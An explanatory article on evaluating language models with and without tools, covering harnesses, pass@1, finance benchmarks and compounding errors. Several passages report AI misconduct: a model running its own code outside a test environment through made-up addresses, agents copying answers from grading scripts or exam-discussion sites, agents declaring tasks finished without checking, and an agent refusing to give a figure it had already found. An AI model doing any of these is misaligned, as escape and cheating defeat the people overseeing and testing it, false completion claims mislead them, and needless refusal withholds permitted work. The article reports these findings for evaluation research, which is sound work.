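# Agentic and single-completion evaluation of language models

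## What a single answer and a multistep episode each measure

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Evaluators test how well a model does some kind of work by giving it a set of tasks and grading what it produces. The tasks and grading rules together make a benchmark. Evaluators run benchmarks in two main ways. They can ask for a single answer and grade it, or they can connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or a command line, let it work through many steps, and grade the final result. Many questions can be tested either way, but a score of 60% means something different in each case.

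In a single completion, the model receives one prompt and gives one answer, with no tool calls or feedback before the evaluator grades it. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this setup as a prompt, a response and grading logic. The model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, but the test is still a single completion because nothing from outside enters the text after the prompt. For example, if the model gets a fact wrong early in its reasoning, it has no search results to correct the error.

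An agentic episode is one attempt at a task in which the model repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides when to stop. The model can only write text, such as a request to open a web page. The software around it, which evaluators call the harness (many papers say scaffold), carries out these requests. The harness consists of the prompts, the tools, the handling of memory, the limits on length or time, and the stopping rule. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for a separate program that hands out tasks and collects grades.

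The loop starts when the harness sends the model a context containing instructions, the task and a description of each tool. The model writes a response, which may contain a tool call, such as a search with its search terms. The harness finds the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches one of the harness's limits. A turn is one model response together with the results of its tool calls.

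Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the full record of an episode, its trajectory, as a chain. At step k the model receives a context Cₖ and generates a response Gₖ, and the environment returns a result Rₖ. With ⊕ for "joined to", an episode of K steps has the trajectory

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where C₁ is the opening prompt. Each new context is the old one with the latest response and result added, so Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ⊕ Gₖ ⊕ Rₖ. A single completion is the short case C₁ ⊕ G₁. In the longer case a misreading at turn 2 stays in the text, and every later response depends partly on it, though a later tool result may also expose it. The formula holds for harnesses that only ever append. Models have a maximum context length, and in a long episode some harnesses cut or summarise old material to stay under it. The trajectory still contains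 everything, but the model no longer sees all of it.

An episode can also change something besides the text. An agent might write that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic distinguishes that claim from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### One question under three conditions

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) contains questions of the sort a junior financial analyst might get. One asks how gross profit per unit at Carvana, an online used-car dealer, changed from 2019 to 2024. This is total gross profit divided by the number of cars sold to retail customers. According to the expert's reference answer, it rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year, because of more efficient operations and technology and new products such as fees on car loans. The benchmark splits this answer into five checks: the two figures, the growth rate and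 the two reasons. A sixth check is for anything that contradicts the expert's answer.

In the closed-book condition, the model receives no documents with the question, so it has to recall two figures from its training text, work out a growth rate over five years and explain the change. Carvana could not publish a full-year 2024 figure until 2025, so a model whose training data end earlier cannot have learned it. The benchmark's experts concentrated on documents from 2024 onwards for this reason. A model with later training data may have been trained on the number many times. A closed-book score therefore mostly reflects what the training data contained and how much of it the model retained, and does not measure whether the model could read a shareholder letter.

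In the supplied-document condition, the evaluator pastes the source text into the prompt. The prompt needs both the 2019 and 2024 Carvana letters to shareholders, because the text of the 2024 letter compares that year with 2023. The two letters contain four candidate figures. For 2024, Carvana reported $6,908 under standard US accounting rules (GAAP) and $7,196 on an adjusted measure that leaves out depreciation, share-based pay and some other items. For 2019, it reported $2,852 under GAAP and $2,883 without the cost of a gift to employees. The expert's answer uses the GAAP figure for 2019 and the adjusted one for 2024. A model that used the GAAP figures for both years would get growth of about 19.4% a year. That is arguably the better answer, but the model would fail two of the five checks.

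This condition tests reading, the choice of a measure, and arithmetic. It doesn't test search, because somebody has already decided which documents matter, and for many tasks that is the hard part. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used a keyword-based ranking program to choose files because its collections of code were far too large to paste into a prompt. In almost half of the cases, at a limit of 27,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the program picked none of the files that the real fix had changed. A model that fails on such a prompt may have failed because it never saw the code it needed.

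In the agentic episode the model starts with the question, today's date and four tools. One searches Google, and another searches EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. A third saves the text of a web page under a name, and a fourth retrieves saved text for the model to read. The EDGAR tool returns only descriptions of filings, and it requires the company's identification number and a range of dates. The model might look up Carvana's number, search for filings from early 2025, save the annual results and read the part on gross profit per unit. It might then find that 2019 is missing, search again with dates in early 2020, read that document too, and calculate the answer. If it gives a tool a bad argument, the harness returns an error and the model has to try another approach. The episode ends when the model writes "FINAL ANSWER:" followed by its answer and sources.

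The multistep episode requires all the reading and arithmetic of the supplied-document condition, plus planning, tool use, recovery from errors and a judgement about when to stop looking. A wrong final answer could come from any of these. A right answer is ambiguous too. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for assistants with tools, points out that a model may have memorised a piece of evidence or found it on the web. A model that already knew both Carvana figures could skip the filings and still pass, and the evaluator would have to read the trajectory to find out.

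### When a task counts as agentic

Giving a model tools does not make the task one that needs them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study of when teams of agents do better than one, wanted only tasks that do. Their definition compares two best cases. Let A be the expected success of the best policy that can interact with the environment, and S the expected success of the best single pass from question to answer. The task is agentic when

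(A − S) / A > δ

where δ is a threshold that can differ from task to task. Suppose the best interactive system solves 60% of the cases and the best single pass solves 15%. The ratio is 0.75: three quarters of the achievable success depends on interaction. If the single pass solved 54%, the ratio would be 0.1, and few people would call the task agentic. As a working rule, Kim and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models do poorly in one shot and need several steps to get anywhere.

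They also require three properties of an agentic benchmark. Later actions must depend on earlier observations, important information must stay hidden until the model retrieves it, and the model must revise its plan as evidence comes in. The Carvana question clearly has the first two. The third is weaker, because the model hardly changes its plan except when it discovers that it needs a second document.

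Taken literally, the formula would never classify a task with fixed questions and answers as agentic. S is a maximum over any function from questions to answers, and one such function is a table of the correct answers, so S would be 1. The definition is useful only if both maxima range over systems that somebody can build, and Kim and colleagues do add that "agentic" is relative to what current models can do. They give the example of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which an evaluator could turn into a tool-using test by adding a calculator, although current models do not need one. They also expect that models may come to solve SWE-bench's software problems, which now require interaction, in a single pass.

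The gain from interaction on the Carvana question could also shrink without any model getting better at reasoning. Once training data include the 2024 results, closed-book answers improve and S rises. A question about the latest quarter would bring the gain back, so the label "agentic" needs a date.

### From fixed question sets to tool use

Most benchmarks of the early 2020s were fixed sets of questions. MMLU, which Mialon and colleagues describe as a test of professional-level knowledge, has over 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 programming problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because the public code their models had trained on already contained solutions to many published problems. They graded each program with unit tests, small checks that the code gives the right outputs. The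 tests ran after the model had finished, so it never saw an error message. FinQA, a finance benchmark, required calculations from company reports. Bigeard and colleagues class it as a static dataset with no support for tool use.

In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues had a model alternate between written thoughts, actions and observations. They gave it questions that Wikipedia passages could answer, but withheld the passages. Instead, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. The finance harness with its four tools builds on this pattern. Jimenez and colleagues made SWE-bench from 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. It began as a supplied-document test, in which the model received the report and some retrieved files and proposed one code change. According to *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of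 Thoughts?* (2024), work on these problems had by then moved on to SWE-agent, a system in which the model acts on the code through a purpose-built interface. GAIA was a test for assistants with tools from the start. Its 466 questions have short, unambiguous answers, but reaching them generally takes some browsing, file reading or calculation.

### What the score belongs to

Evaluators commonly report both kinds of test as pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It is the simplest case of a measure that Chen and colleagues used for HumanEval, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds (a stricter relative, pass^k, requires all k to succeed). With N tasks, m attempts at each, and cᵢ successes on task i,

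pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / m)

A task that the model solves in seven attempts out of ten contributes 0.7. Most evaluators of agents make only one run, meaning one pass of a model and harness through every task. Each task then contributes 0 or 1, and the estimate is the fraction solved.

In HumanEval, an attempt is one program, which the model writes without running it. In an agentic coding episode, the model may write a program, run it, read the error and repair it a dozen times, and all of that counts as one attempt. Chen and colleagues treated drawing many samples and keeping one that passes as an approximation of the trial and repair that programmers do. In an agentic episode, much of that trial and repair happens inside the attempt, so agentic pass@1 measures something different from single-completion pass@1, even on identical problems.

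The result of a multistep episode depends on the harness and the environment as well as the model. For Anthropic, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, and Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent as a pair of the two. The GAIA results in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) list the harness and the model in separate columns. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the harness can affect the result. Some models write their tool calls as ordinary text in a set format, which the harness has to interpret. If the model adds a stray comma, a strict harness rejects the call and a lenient one runs it, so the same output can fail in one harness and succeed in another. The environment can also affect the result, since a live website may change between episodes.

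Such effects also occur in single completions. Mialon and colleagues note that many ordinary benchmarks are sensitive to the wording and number of prompts. But the surrounding software processes the input and output of a single completion only once, whereas in an episode it does so at every turn, which can affect scores substantially. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish between comparing how much each model contributes under a fixed harness and comparing how well complete products perform. The second comparison is useful for choosing a product to buy, while someone comparing models needs the first and needs to know that the harness and environment were the same for each model.

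## Testing the same questions with and without tools

To measure what tools add, an evaluator gives one model the same questions with and without tools and has the same grader mark both sets of answers. The difference in score is the effect of the tools if nothing else changed. In published comparisons, other things often changed too, such as the amount of reasoning the model could do, the search engine, or the model itself.

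A single pair of scores gives only the total effect. An evaluator who wants to know where a gain comes from can add conditions one at a time:

| Condition | What the model gets | What the comparison tells the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book | The question alone | How much the model can answer from training |
| Repeated closed book | The question, asked as often as an agent's budget allows | Whether extra attempts help without new information |
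| Supplied document | The question and the source text | Whether the model can use the right facts once it has them |
| Web search | The question and a search tool | How much the model loses by having to find the source |
| Specialised data tools | Search plus, say, a database of company accounts | Whether general search was the weak point |
| Full research agent | All of these, with planning and many rounds of work | Whether a longer process adds anything to the same sources |

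The supplied-document condition is especially useful for finding out why a model fails. If a model gets the Carvana question wrong with both shareholder letters in its prompt, a better search tool won't help. If it answers correctly with the letters but fails with search, the evaluator should look at what it searched for.

Comparing the results question by question is also useful. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and adding search turns 60 wrong answers into right ones and 40 right answers into wrong ones. The score rises by (60 − 40)/500, or 4 percentage points, although the result changed on a fifth of the questions. Some of those results would have changed on a rerun anyway. The rest of the 40 losses are worth reading closely because the model could answer those questions without search.

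The model version, reasoning setting, token limit and grading rules should be the same with and without tools, including the rule for grading "I don't know". The prompt has to change, since an instruction to search makes no sense without a search tool, but the evaluator can keep the change small and publish both versions.

Even in a careful test that adds components one at a time, the gain credited to each can depend on the order. *FINNEXTASSIST* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial research system with two small helper models. One standardises financial tables, and the other puts share prices, news and filings on a common timeline. On calculation items, the system scored 55.0 out of 100 with neither helper, 61.1 with the table helper alone, 66.4 with the timeline helper alone and 75.0 with both. The table helper therefore adds 6.1 points if it comes first and 8.6 if it comes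 second. An evaluator who tests only one order will see only one of these gains.

### Repeated attempts at equal cost

Evaluators often leave out the repeated closed-book condition, in which the model answers each question several times without tools. This condition tests whether part of an agent's advantage comes from extra computation, since an agent calls its model many times per question. The evaluator generates as many single completions as the cost of one agentic episode would cover, then selects one answer from them. If an episode costs 60 cents and a completion costs 5 cents, the evaluator generates twelve completions.

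Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *AI Agents That Matter*, comparing three published agents with three simple baselines on the HumanEval programming problems. Of the agents, LDB debugs its own code, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write down why an attempt failed before it tries again. The "retry" baseline called the model up to five times, stopping when a program passed the problem's example tests. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0 to 0.5. "Escalation" began with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

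The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the gains on this benchmark, because the papers proposing those methods had not compared them with plain retrying. They acknowledged that these methods might help on harder problems such as SWE-bench. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the result is weak evidence about agents in 2026, but the reason for running the baseline still applies.

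The simple baselines had one important advantage because they could use the example tests to decide when to stop. If a model is right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts is right is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 98.6%. With a reliable checker, an evaluator can find a right answer nearly that often. An answer picked at random without a checker is still right only 30% of the time. Most financial questions have no such checker. The usual substitute is a majority vote, which works only if the wrong answers differ from one another more than the right ones do.

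Voting also can't supply a missing fact. If a model's training data ended in 2023, twelve closed-book attempts at Carvana's 2024 gross profit per unit will produce twelve guesses. The voting baseline is so most informative on mathematics and programming, where the model may already have all the information it needs. On questions about recent company results, an agent that beats the baseline has probably gained from information as well as from computation.

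Some newer benchmarks report the cost of each attempt. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tested 23 agents on software design, Claude Opus 5.5 at its "high" reasoning setting cost 47 cents a task, 10% as much as the top agent, and reached 61% of that agent's score.

### Company reports with and without search

In *FinDeepResearch*, Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2025) report the most widely comparable results in finance. They chose 64 listed companies, eight from each of eight stock markets, and asked each system for a report on every company in English, Chinese or Indonesian. Each report had to fill in a fixed template with six sections, from a company overview to share performance. Language models drafted the reference answers from company documents and market data, and financial experts checked them in two rounds.

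Each report contains 247 graded items, for a total of 15,808. An item is worth one mark if it requires finding or calculating a figure, and two if it requires summary or interpretation. The 103 two-mark items account for 206 of the 350 marks available per report, so a system can earn a fair number of marks by describing a company sensibly, even if it has none of the latest figures.

Zhu, Ng and colleagues tested five models, both with reasoning alone and with search, and six commercial or open research agents. Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, later extended it to eight models and seven research agents. Their averages were 20.6 out of 100 for reasoning alone, 24.2 with search and 32.0 for research agents. The market-by-market scores in the original study give the same 20.6 and 24.2 for its five models, and 31.0 for its six agents. The later average for agents is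 one point higher because it includes Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research, which scored 38.0.

The rise from 20.6 to 24.2 describes hardly any of the individual models. Averaging the original scores over the eight markets gives these results:

| Model | Reasoning alone | With search | Change | Research agent of the same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.6 | 33.0 | +13.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.3 | 25.8 | +4.5 | – |
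| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2 | 23.9 | +2.7 | 36.2 |
| Grok 4 | 21.9 | 22.1 | +0.2 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.2 | 16.0 | −3.2 | – |

Excluding GPT-5, the average gain from search is about one point. In the larger set, four of the eight models gained less than a point.

GPT-5's gain was concentrated in one section. Li and colleagues report that its score on the financial performance section, which consists mostly of figures from the accounts, rose from 12.8 without search to 53.9 with search. Its scores fell from 41.7 to 38.2 on the company overview, from 40.5 to 33.0 on risks and from 41.8 to 37.7 on governance. However, Zhu, Ng and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort without search and at medium effort with it. The losses could therefore come from search or from the lower effort, and the overall gain might have been larger at equal effort.

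The search tools differed too. Gemini used Google's search, Claude used Anthropic's, and DeepSeek used a plug-in that returned at most eight results. The table therefore can't show whether GPT-5 is better at using search or had a better search tool.

The step from search to research agent is even harder to interpret, because the groups contain different models. OpenAI's research agent, which scored highest in the original study at 37.9, runs on o3, which has no counterpart in the other groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 allow the closest to a fair three-way comparison, and both gained under 3 points from search and more than 12 further points as research agents. Even in these cases, the research agent may use a differently trained model, because Zhu, Ng and colleagues describe Google's agent as fine-tuned for research. Research agents also don't always score well. Mistral's averaged 17.7,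 below every model without search.

Three example questions show how the conditions differed. GPT-5 without search gave no figure for one company's pre-tax income, but with search it found the correct $1,721 million. Only the research agent gave a good answer when asked to judge another company's profitability and the quality of its earnings. All three did badly on the volatility of a share price over a year. The correct value was 17.40%, but GPT-5 gave no figure with or without search, and the research agent answered 20.10%. That calculation needs a long series of adjusted daily prices, which a web search seldom returns.

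### Web search against a financial database

*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) separated search from specialised data tools on a much narrower task. Each of its 500 questions asks for one number, such as Stryker's amortisation of intangible assets in 2020 ($472 million). The questions cover companies in 41 countries and range from balance-sheet items to the number of cinema systems Imax had on order. GPT-5.2 marked each answer right or wrong, allowing for differences in units.

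In one condition the agent had web search only. In the other it also had three tools for a financial database: one finds a company's identifier, one lists the available measures, and one retrieves a value for a given period. Kim and Huang ran both conditions with extended reasoning on and off. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only with the database, which makes 14 configurations:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
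|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 23.0% | 64.0% | 51.2% | – |
| Web search, reasoning | 19.8% | 69.2% | 70.8% | – |
| Database | 88.0% | 86.6% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| Database, reasoning | 90.8% | 90.6% | 89.2% | 86.0% |

With reasoning on, the database raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 71.0 points, Gemini 3 Pro's by 21.4 and GPT-5.2's by 18.4. There was no closed-book condition, so these figures measure what a database adds to web search, not the effect of having any tools.

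Kim and Huang attribute about 35 of Claude's 71 points to giving up. With web search alone, Claude found relevant information in 55% of cases but didn't commit to an answer, either declining or searching until the 120-second limit. The rate was 8% for GPT-5.2 and under 1% for Gemini. In one case, a search result contained the requested revenue figure, but Claude replied that it could not verify the number from primary sources and recommended the company's investor relations page. The grader counts that reply as wrong, as it would an invented number, although a user might much prefer the refusal.

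Kim and Huang attribute the other 36 points to Claude's weaker search tool. It returned short extracts from web pages, while the tools of GPT-5.2 and Gemini could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. The two causes are hard to separate, since an agent that can't open a filing has good reason to say it can't verify a figure. It may also spend its time on further searches. Claude averaged 12.3 searches per question, and Gemini averaged 4.1. Kim and Huang didn't run Claude with a tool that opens pages, or with a longer time limit, and either run would have directly tested how they split the points between the two causes. An appendix to their paper also describes the short extracts as a problem for all the models, which fits poorly with the main text's explanation.

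Both authors work for Daloopa, the company that sells the database. They disclose this and list the single data source as a limitation. The design favours the product because they drew the questions and correct answers from the same database that the tools search, so every answer was certain to be there. The database may not contain the answers to an analyst's own questions, so 90.8% is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how the tools would do on them.

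Kim and Huang conclude that tools matter more than the choice of model. With the database and reasoning on, the three leading models scored within 1.6 points of one another. But with web search and reasoning, their scores ranged from 19.8% to 70.8%, so a buyer without such a database would need to choose a model carefully.

### Current scores on general tests

AI developers now publish some pairs of results, with and without tools, in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One common test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects. Anthropic runs it once with reasoning alone and once with tools for searching the web, opening web pages and running code. A web summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, and a forum post lists those from the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5. LLM Reference's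 *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's self-reported pair.

The other pairs are from two Anthropic *System Cards* (2026), one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and one for Claude Opus 5. Chartography is a set of 100 tasks on reading unusual charts, and ArXivMath's problems come from recent mathematics papers.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | +7.9 |
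| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | +5.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 37.8% | 51.5% | +13.7 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | +43.6 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | +53.4 |
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.33% | 93.88% | +2.55 |
| ArXivMath | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 91.3% | +0.5 |

The effect of tools depends on the task. On Chartography, where models could use tools to crop the image and run code on it, scores doubled or nearly tripled. Tools also narrowed Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 from 13.0 points to 3.2. They made less difference on ArXivMath, where there was little left to gain. Anthropic ran each of the test's 49 problems four times, and Mythos 5.1 was right in 179 of 196 attempts without tools and 184 with them. Opus 5's totals with and without tools differed by one attempt.

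On Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools and trailed it by 0.2 points with them. Differences in set-up could easily account for a reversal that small, and Anthropic's set-up for runs with tools varied between models. The Mythos Preview run allowed up to 3 million tokens per question, while the later runs for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 allowed up to 1 million. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also restricted the page-opening tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, after finding that a model could use made-up addresses to run its own code outside the test environment.

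Web access also lets a model find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam, has another model read every transcript for signs that the answer came from such a site, and marks confirmed cases as wrong. When a better detector found three more cases for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the with-tools score from 53.1% to 53.0%. In the closed-book condition, the questions may still be in the training data, which filtering the tools can't fix.

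### Why tools help and why they can hurt

The most obvious benefit of tools is access to facts that the model never learned or doesn't recall precisely, as with GPT-5's jump on company accounts. Tools also allow exact calculation. In the system that Li and colleagues built, the model calls small programs to work out ratios, returns and currency conversions. The system scored 75.0 on calculation items with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.1 points above the next best system, and still scored 67.5 with GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. Li and colleagues were testing their own product, which also drew on better data than its rivals, so the calculators explain only part of its lead.

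Tools can also let a model check its work, as when an agent reading a chart enlarges the part it is unsure about.

Everything a tool returns goes into the context, including outdated figures and pages about the wrong company. Li and colleagues suggest that searching without organising the results can add as much noise as useful evidence. With search, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower on all six sections of the company report, including a drop from 33.6 to 24.9 on risk factors, a subject on which it could already say something reasonable from memory. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion, but the scores alone can't establish that noise was the cause.

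More steps also give the model more chances to spoil a good answer. Kim and Huang found cases in which an agent retrieved the correct half-year figure, then made it wrong by adjusting it to fit calendar dates.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a task takes 20 steps, that each step succeeds 98% of the time, and that one error ruins the answer. If the steps are independent, the probability of success is

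0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so a third of the episodes fail although each step is very reliable. Now suppose that the agent catches and repairs three quarters of its errors. The chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 2% to 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5%, and

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

Checking thus cuts the failure rate from 33% to about 10%, so feedback from tools can outweigh the risk of a longer process. An agent that seldom detects its mistakes gets little of this benefit and can do worse than a model that answers immediately.

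Real steps aren't independent, so the exact probability that they all succeed is the chance that step 1 succeeds, times the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did, and so on. An average success rate over all the steps in a set of trajectories includes steps that came after a mistake, when the agent was already working from bad information. Using that average in the formula can make the agent look less reliable than it is.

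Kim and Huang report one such dependence. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 92.9% of questions correctly when its first search of the database's list of measures found the right one, and 76.6% when that search missed and it made between 4 and 18 further calls. They attribute the gap mainly to question difficulty, since a hard question makes the first search more likely to miss and the later steps more likely to fail. The model still answered most questions correctly after a miss, contrary to the assumption that one error ruins the answer.

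Overall success also depends on how much difficulty varies between tasks. If half the tasks have steps that never fail and the other half have steps that succeed 96% of the time, the average step success rate is still 98%. But overall success over 20 steps is (1 + 0.96²⁰)/2, or about 72%, compared with 67% when all tasks are alike. Real benchmarks can be just as uneven. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, Anthropic found that a given model's success rate was either at least 80% or at most 20% on two thirds of the tasks.

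The assumption about catching errors is even weaker, because the misunderstanding that causes an error can also keep the agent from noticing it during a check. Daloopa's database labels a financial year that runs from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022. An agent that expects the label 2023 will retrieve the wrong year's revenue, and if it repeats the query to make sure, it will get the same wrong number. Confusion over periods caused 29 of the 46 errors that Claude Opus 4.5 made in its best configuration.

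## Building the harness and measuring its effect

How often an agent makes errors, and how many of them it catches, depends partly on how its harness is built. Finance Agent v2, a harness for financial questions, illustrates most of the choices involved. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in it for *FrontierFinance*. It succeeds the four-tool harness that Bigeard and colleagues used for questions like the one about Carvana, and adds a calculator and a tool for share prices.

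### Tools and their descriptions

The only information a model has about a tool is its name, its description and the arguments it accepts. Providers restrict all three differently. Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI's interface rejects a type of argument that Google's accepts, so a builder testing both companies' models has to simplify the tool or define it twice. When a model misinterprets a description, the trajectory usually contains rejected calls, or a general web search when the filings tool would have found the document.

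The builder also has to choose between narrow and general tools. A typed tool performs one fixed operation with set arguments, such as searching a folder for a word. A shell, such as Bash, is a command line on which the model can run any command or program it writes. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 174 office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They also tested three variants: both kinds of tool together, a shell with a folder where the agent could save its own programs for later tasks, and short programs that could call only the typed tools.

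| Tools | TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell and saved programs | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |
| Programs calling typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |

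Averaged over the two models, scores were 24.6 points higher with the shell than with typed tools on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). The shell also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Adding typed tools to the shell did not measurably change the score.

The larger gap may partly reflect the quality of the typed tools. TheAgentCompany came with none, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, which covered the services the tasks needed but not everything a shell could reach. The gap was much smaller on APEX-Agents, which had its own typed tools. The kind of work also matters, since all five versions scored about the same in corporate law.

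On TheAgentCompany, 16.2% of the calls from agents with typed tools exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, against 0.3% with the shell. Mak and colleagues suggest that a shell command can bundle several repeated operations into one call, so the higher rate may not mean that agents with typed tools were stuck. When agents with typed tools failed, they had mostly left work unfinished or had trouble reaching a service, while agents with a shell had most often announced that they were finished without checking.

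The shell also let agents cheat. During development, some took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of messaging them. Mak and colleagues blocked both methods before the runs they reported. Otherwise, part of the shell's advantage would have come from cheating.

### What the model sees after an error

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe a case where one misleading error message largely determined the result. In their benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records page by page from an unreliable service. On one task, GPT-4o began all 30 episodes by requesting page 0, although the numbering started at 1. The service rejected the call but marked the error as worth retrying, as it did for temporary faults. In 14 episodes, the model tried page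 1 after three or four rejections and solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same call four to nine times and then submitted no records.

A message saying that pages start at 1 would probably have let the model recover in most of those episodes. Whether the builder should add it depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Bad error messages are a defect in a test of data cleaning, but they may belong in a test of coping with unreliable services. In either case, a run of identical failed calls in the trajectory is a reason to read the error the model received.

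A harness can also guide the model after a failure. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a common harness for seven benchmarks. When an action fails, the harness returns the error with an instruction not to repeat the mistake and, after several failures, to try a completely different approach. This guidance may raise scores, but it also means the agent needs less judgement of its own.

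Some errors come from the model's own behavior. In the finance harness, 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on websites that hadn't appeared in its search results. It took these addresses from memory, and they failed more often than addresses from search results because the page didn't exist or blocked automated access. Fable 5 still had the highest score of the nine models, so failed page loads alone are weak evidence of poor research.

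### Storing and recalling long documents

An annual report can take up much of a model's context. Finance Agent v2 therefore saves web pages outside the context, and the agent uses a retrieval tool to ask a language model questions about the saved text. Only the reply enters the agent's context, so the result depends on the question. An agent that asks for Carvana's gross profit per unit might get the GAAP figure and never learn that the letter it came from also contains an adjusted one. To find such an error, an evaluator has to compare the reply with the saved page, because the trajectory will show a sensible question followed by a correct number.

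When the context fills up, a harness can also store old material somewhere the model can search, instead of cutting or summarising it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues note that a model may solve a long task with searchable memory and fail the same task when the harness drops early results. The typical sign of this failure is that the agent looks up something it already found. Even when everything fits, some harnesses keep actions, results and errors in separate fields, while others join them into one long chat history.

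### Limits and reasoning effort

Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues limited each finance episode to 200 tool calls and 300 seconds, and stated both limits in the prompt. The call limit probably mattered little, since no model averaged more than 47 calls. The time limit was tighter. Kimi K3 averaged 336 seconds per question, including writing the answer, and GLM 5.2 averaged 297, so some of their episodes may well have run out of time. Speed also depends on the company that hosts the model, so a time limit can lower a score for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's research.

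A limit on turns affects models differently depending on how they group their calls. In the finance harness, GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 46.3 calls in 8.9 turns, while Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 24.8 calls in 25.9 turns. A limit of 20 turns would have cut short the average Gemini episode but not the average GPT episode, even though the GPT episode contained almost twice as many calls.

UniACE has a 20-step limit, and running out of steps accounted for 32.4% of the failure labels for GPT-5-mini and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On one set of web-browsing tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 14.5 steps and scored 36.2%, while DeepSeek averaged 19.9 steps and scored 4.0%. DeepSeek's average is so close to the limit that it suggests most of its episodes ended before it had finished. An evaluator could test this by raising the limit and rerunning the tasks.

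Limits on output can make a task impossible. One ComtradeBench task required the model to write out 750 records at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens. The harness allowed at most 12,000, so no model could return more than about 30% of the records. The six models that attempted the task scored between 0 and 0.127 out of 1. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues noticed the problem and left the task out of their main results.

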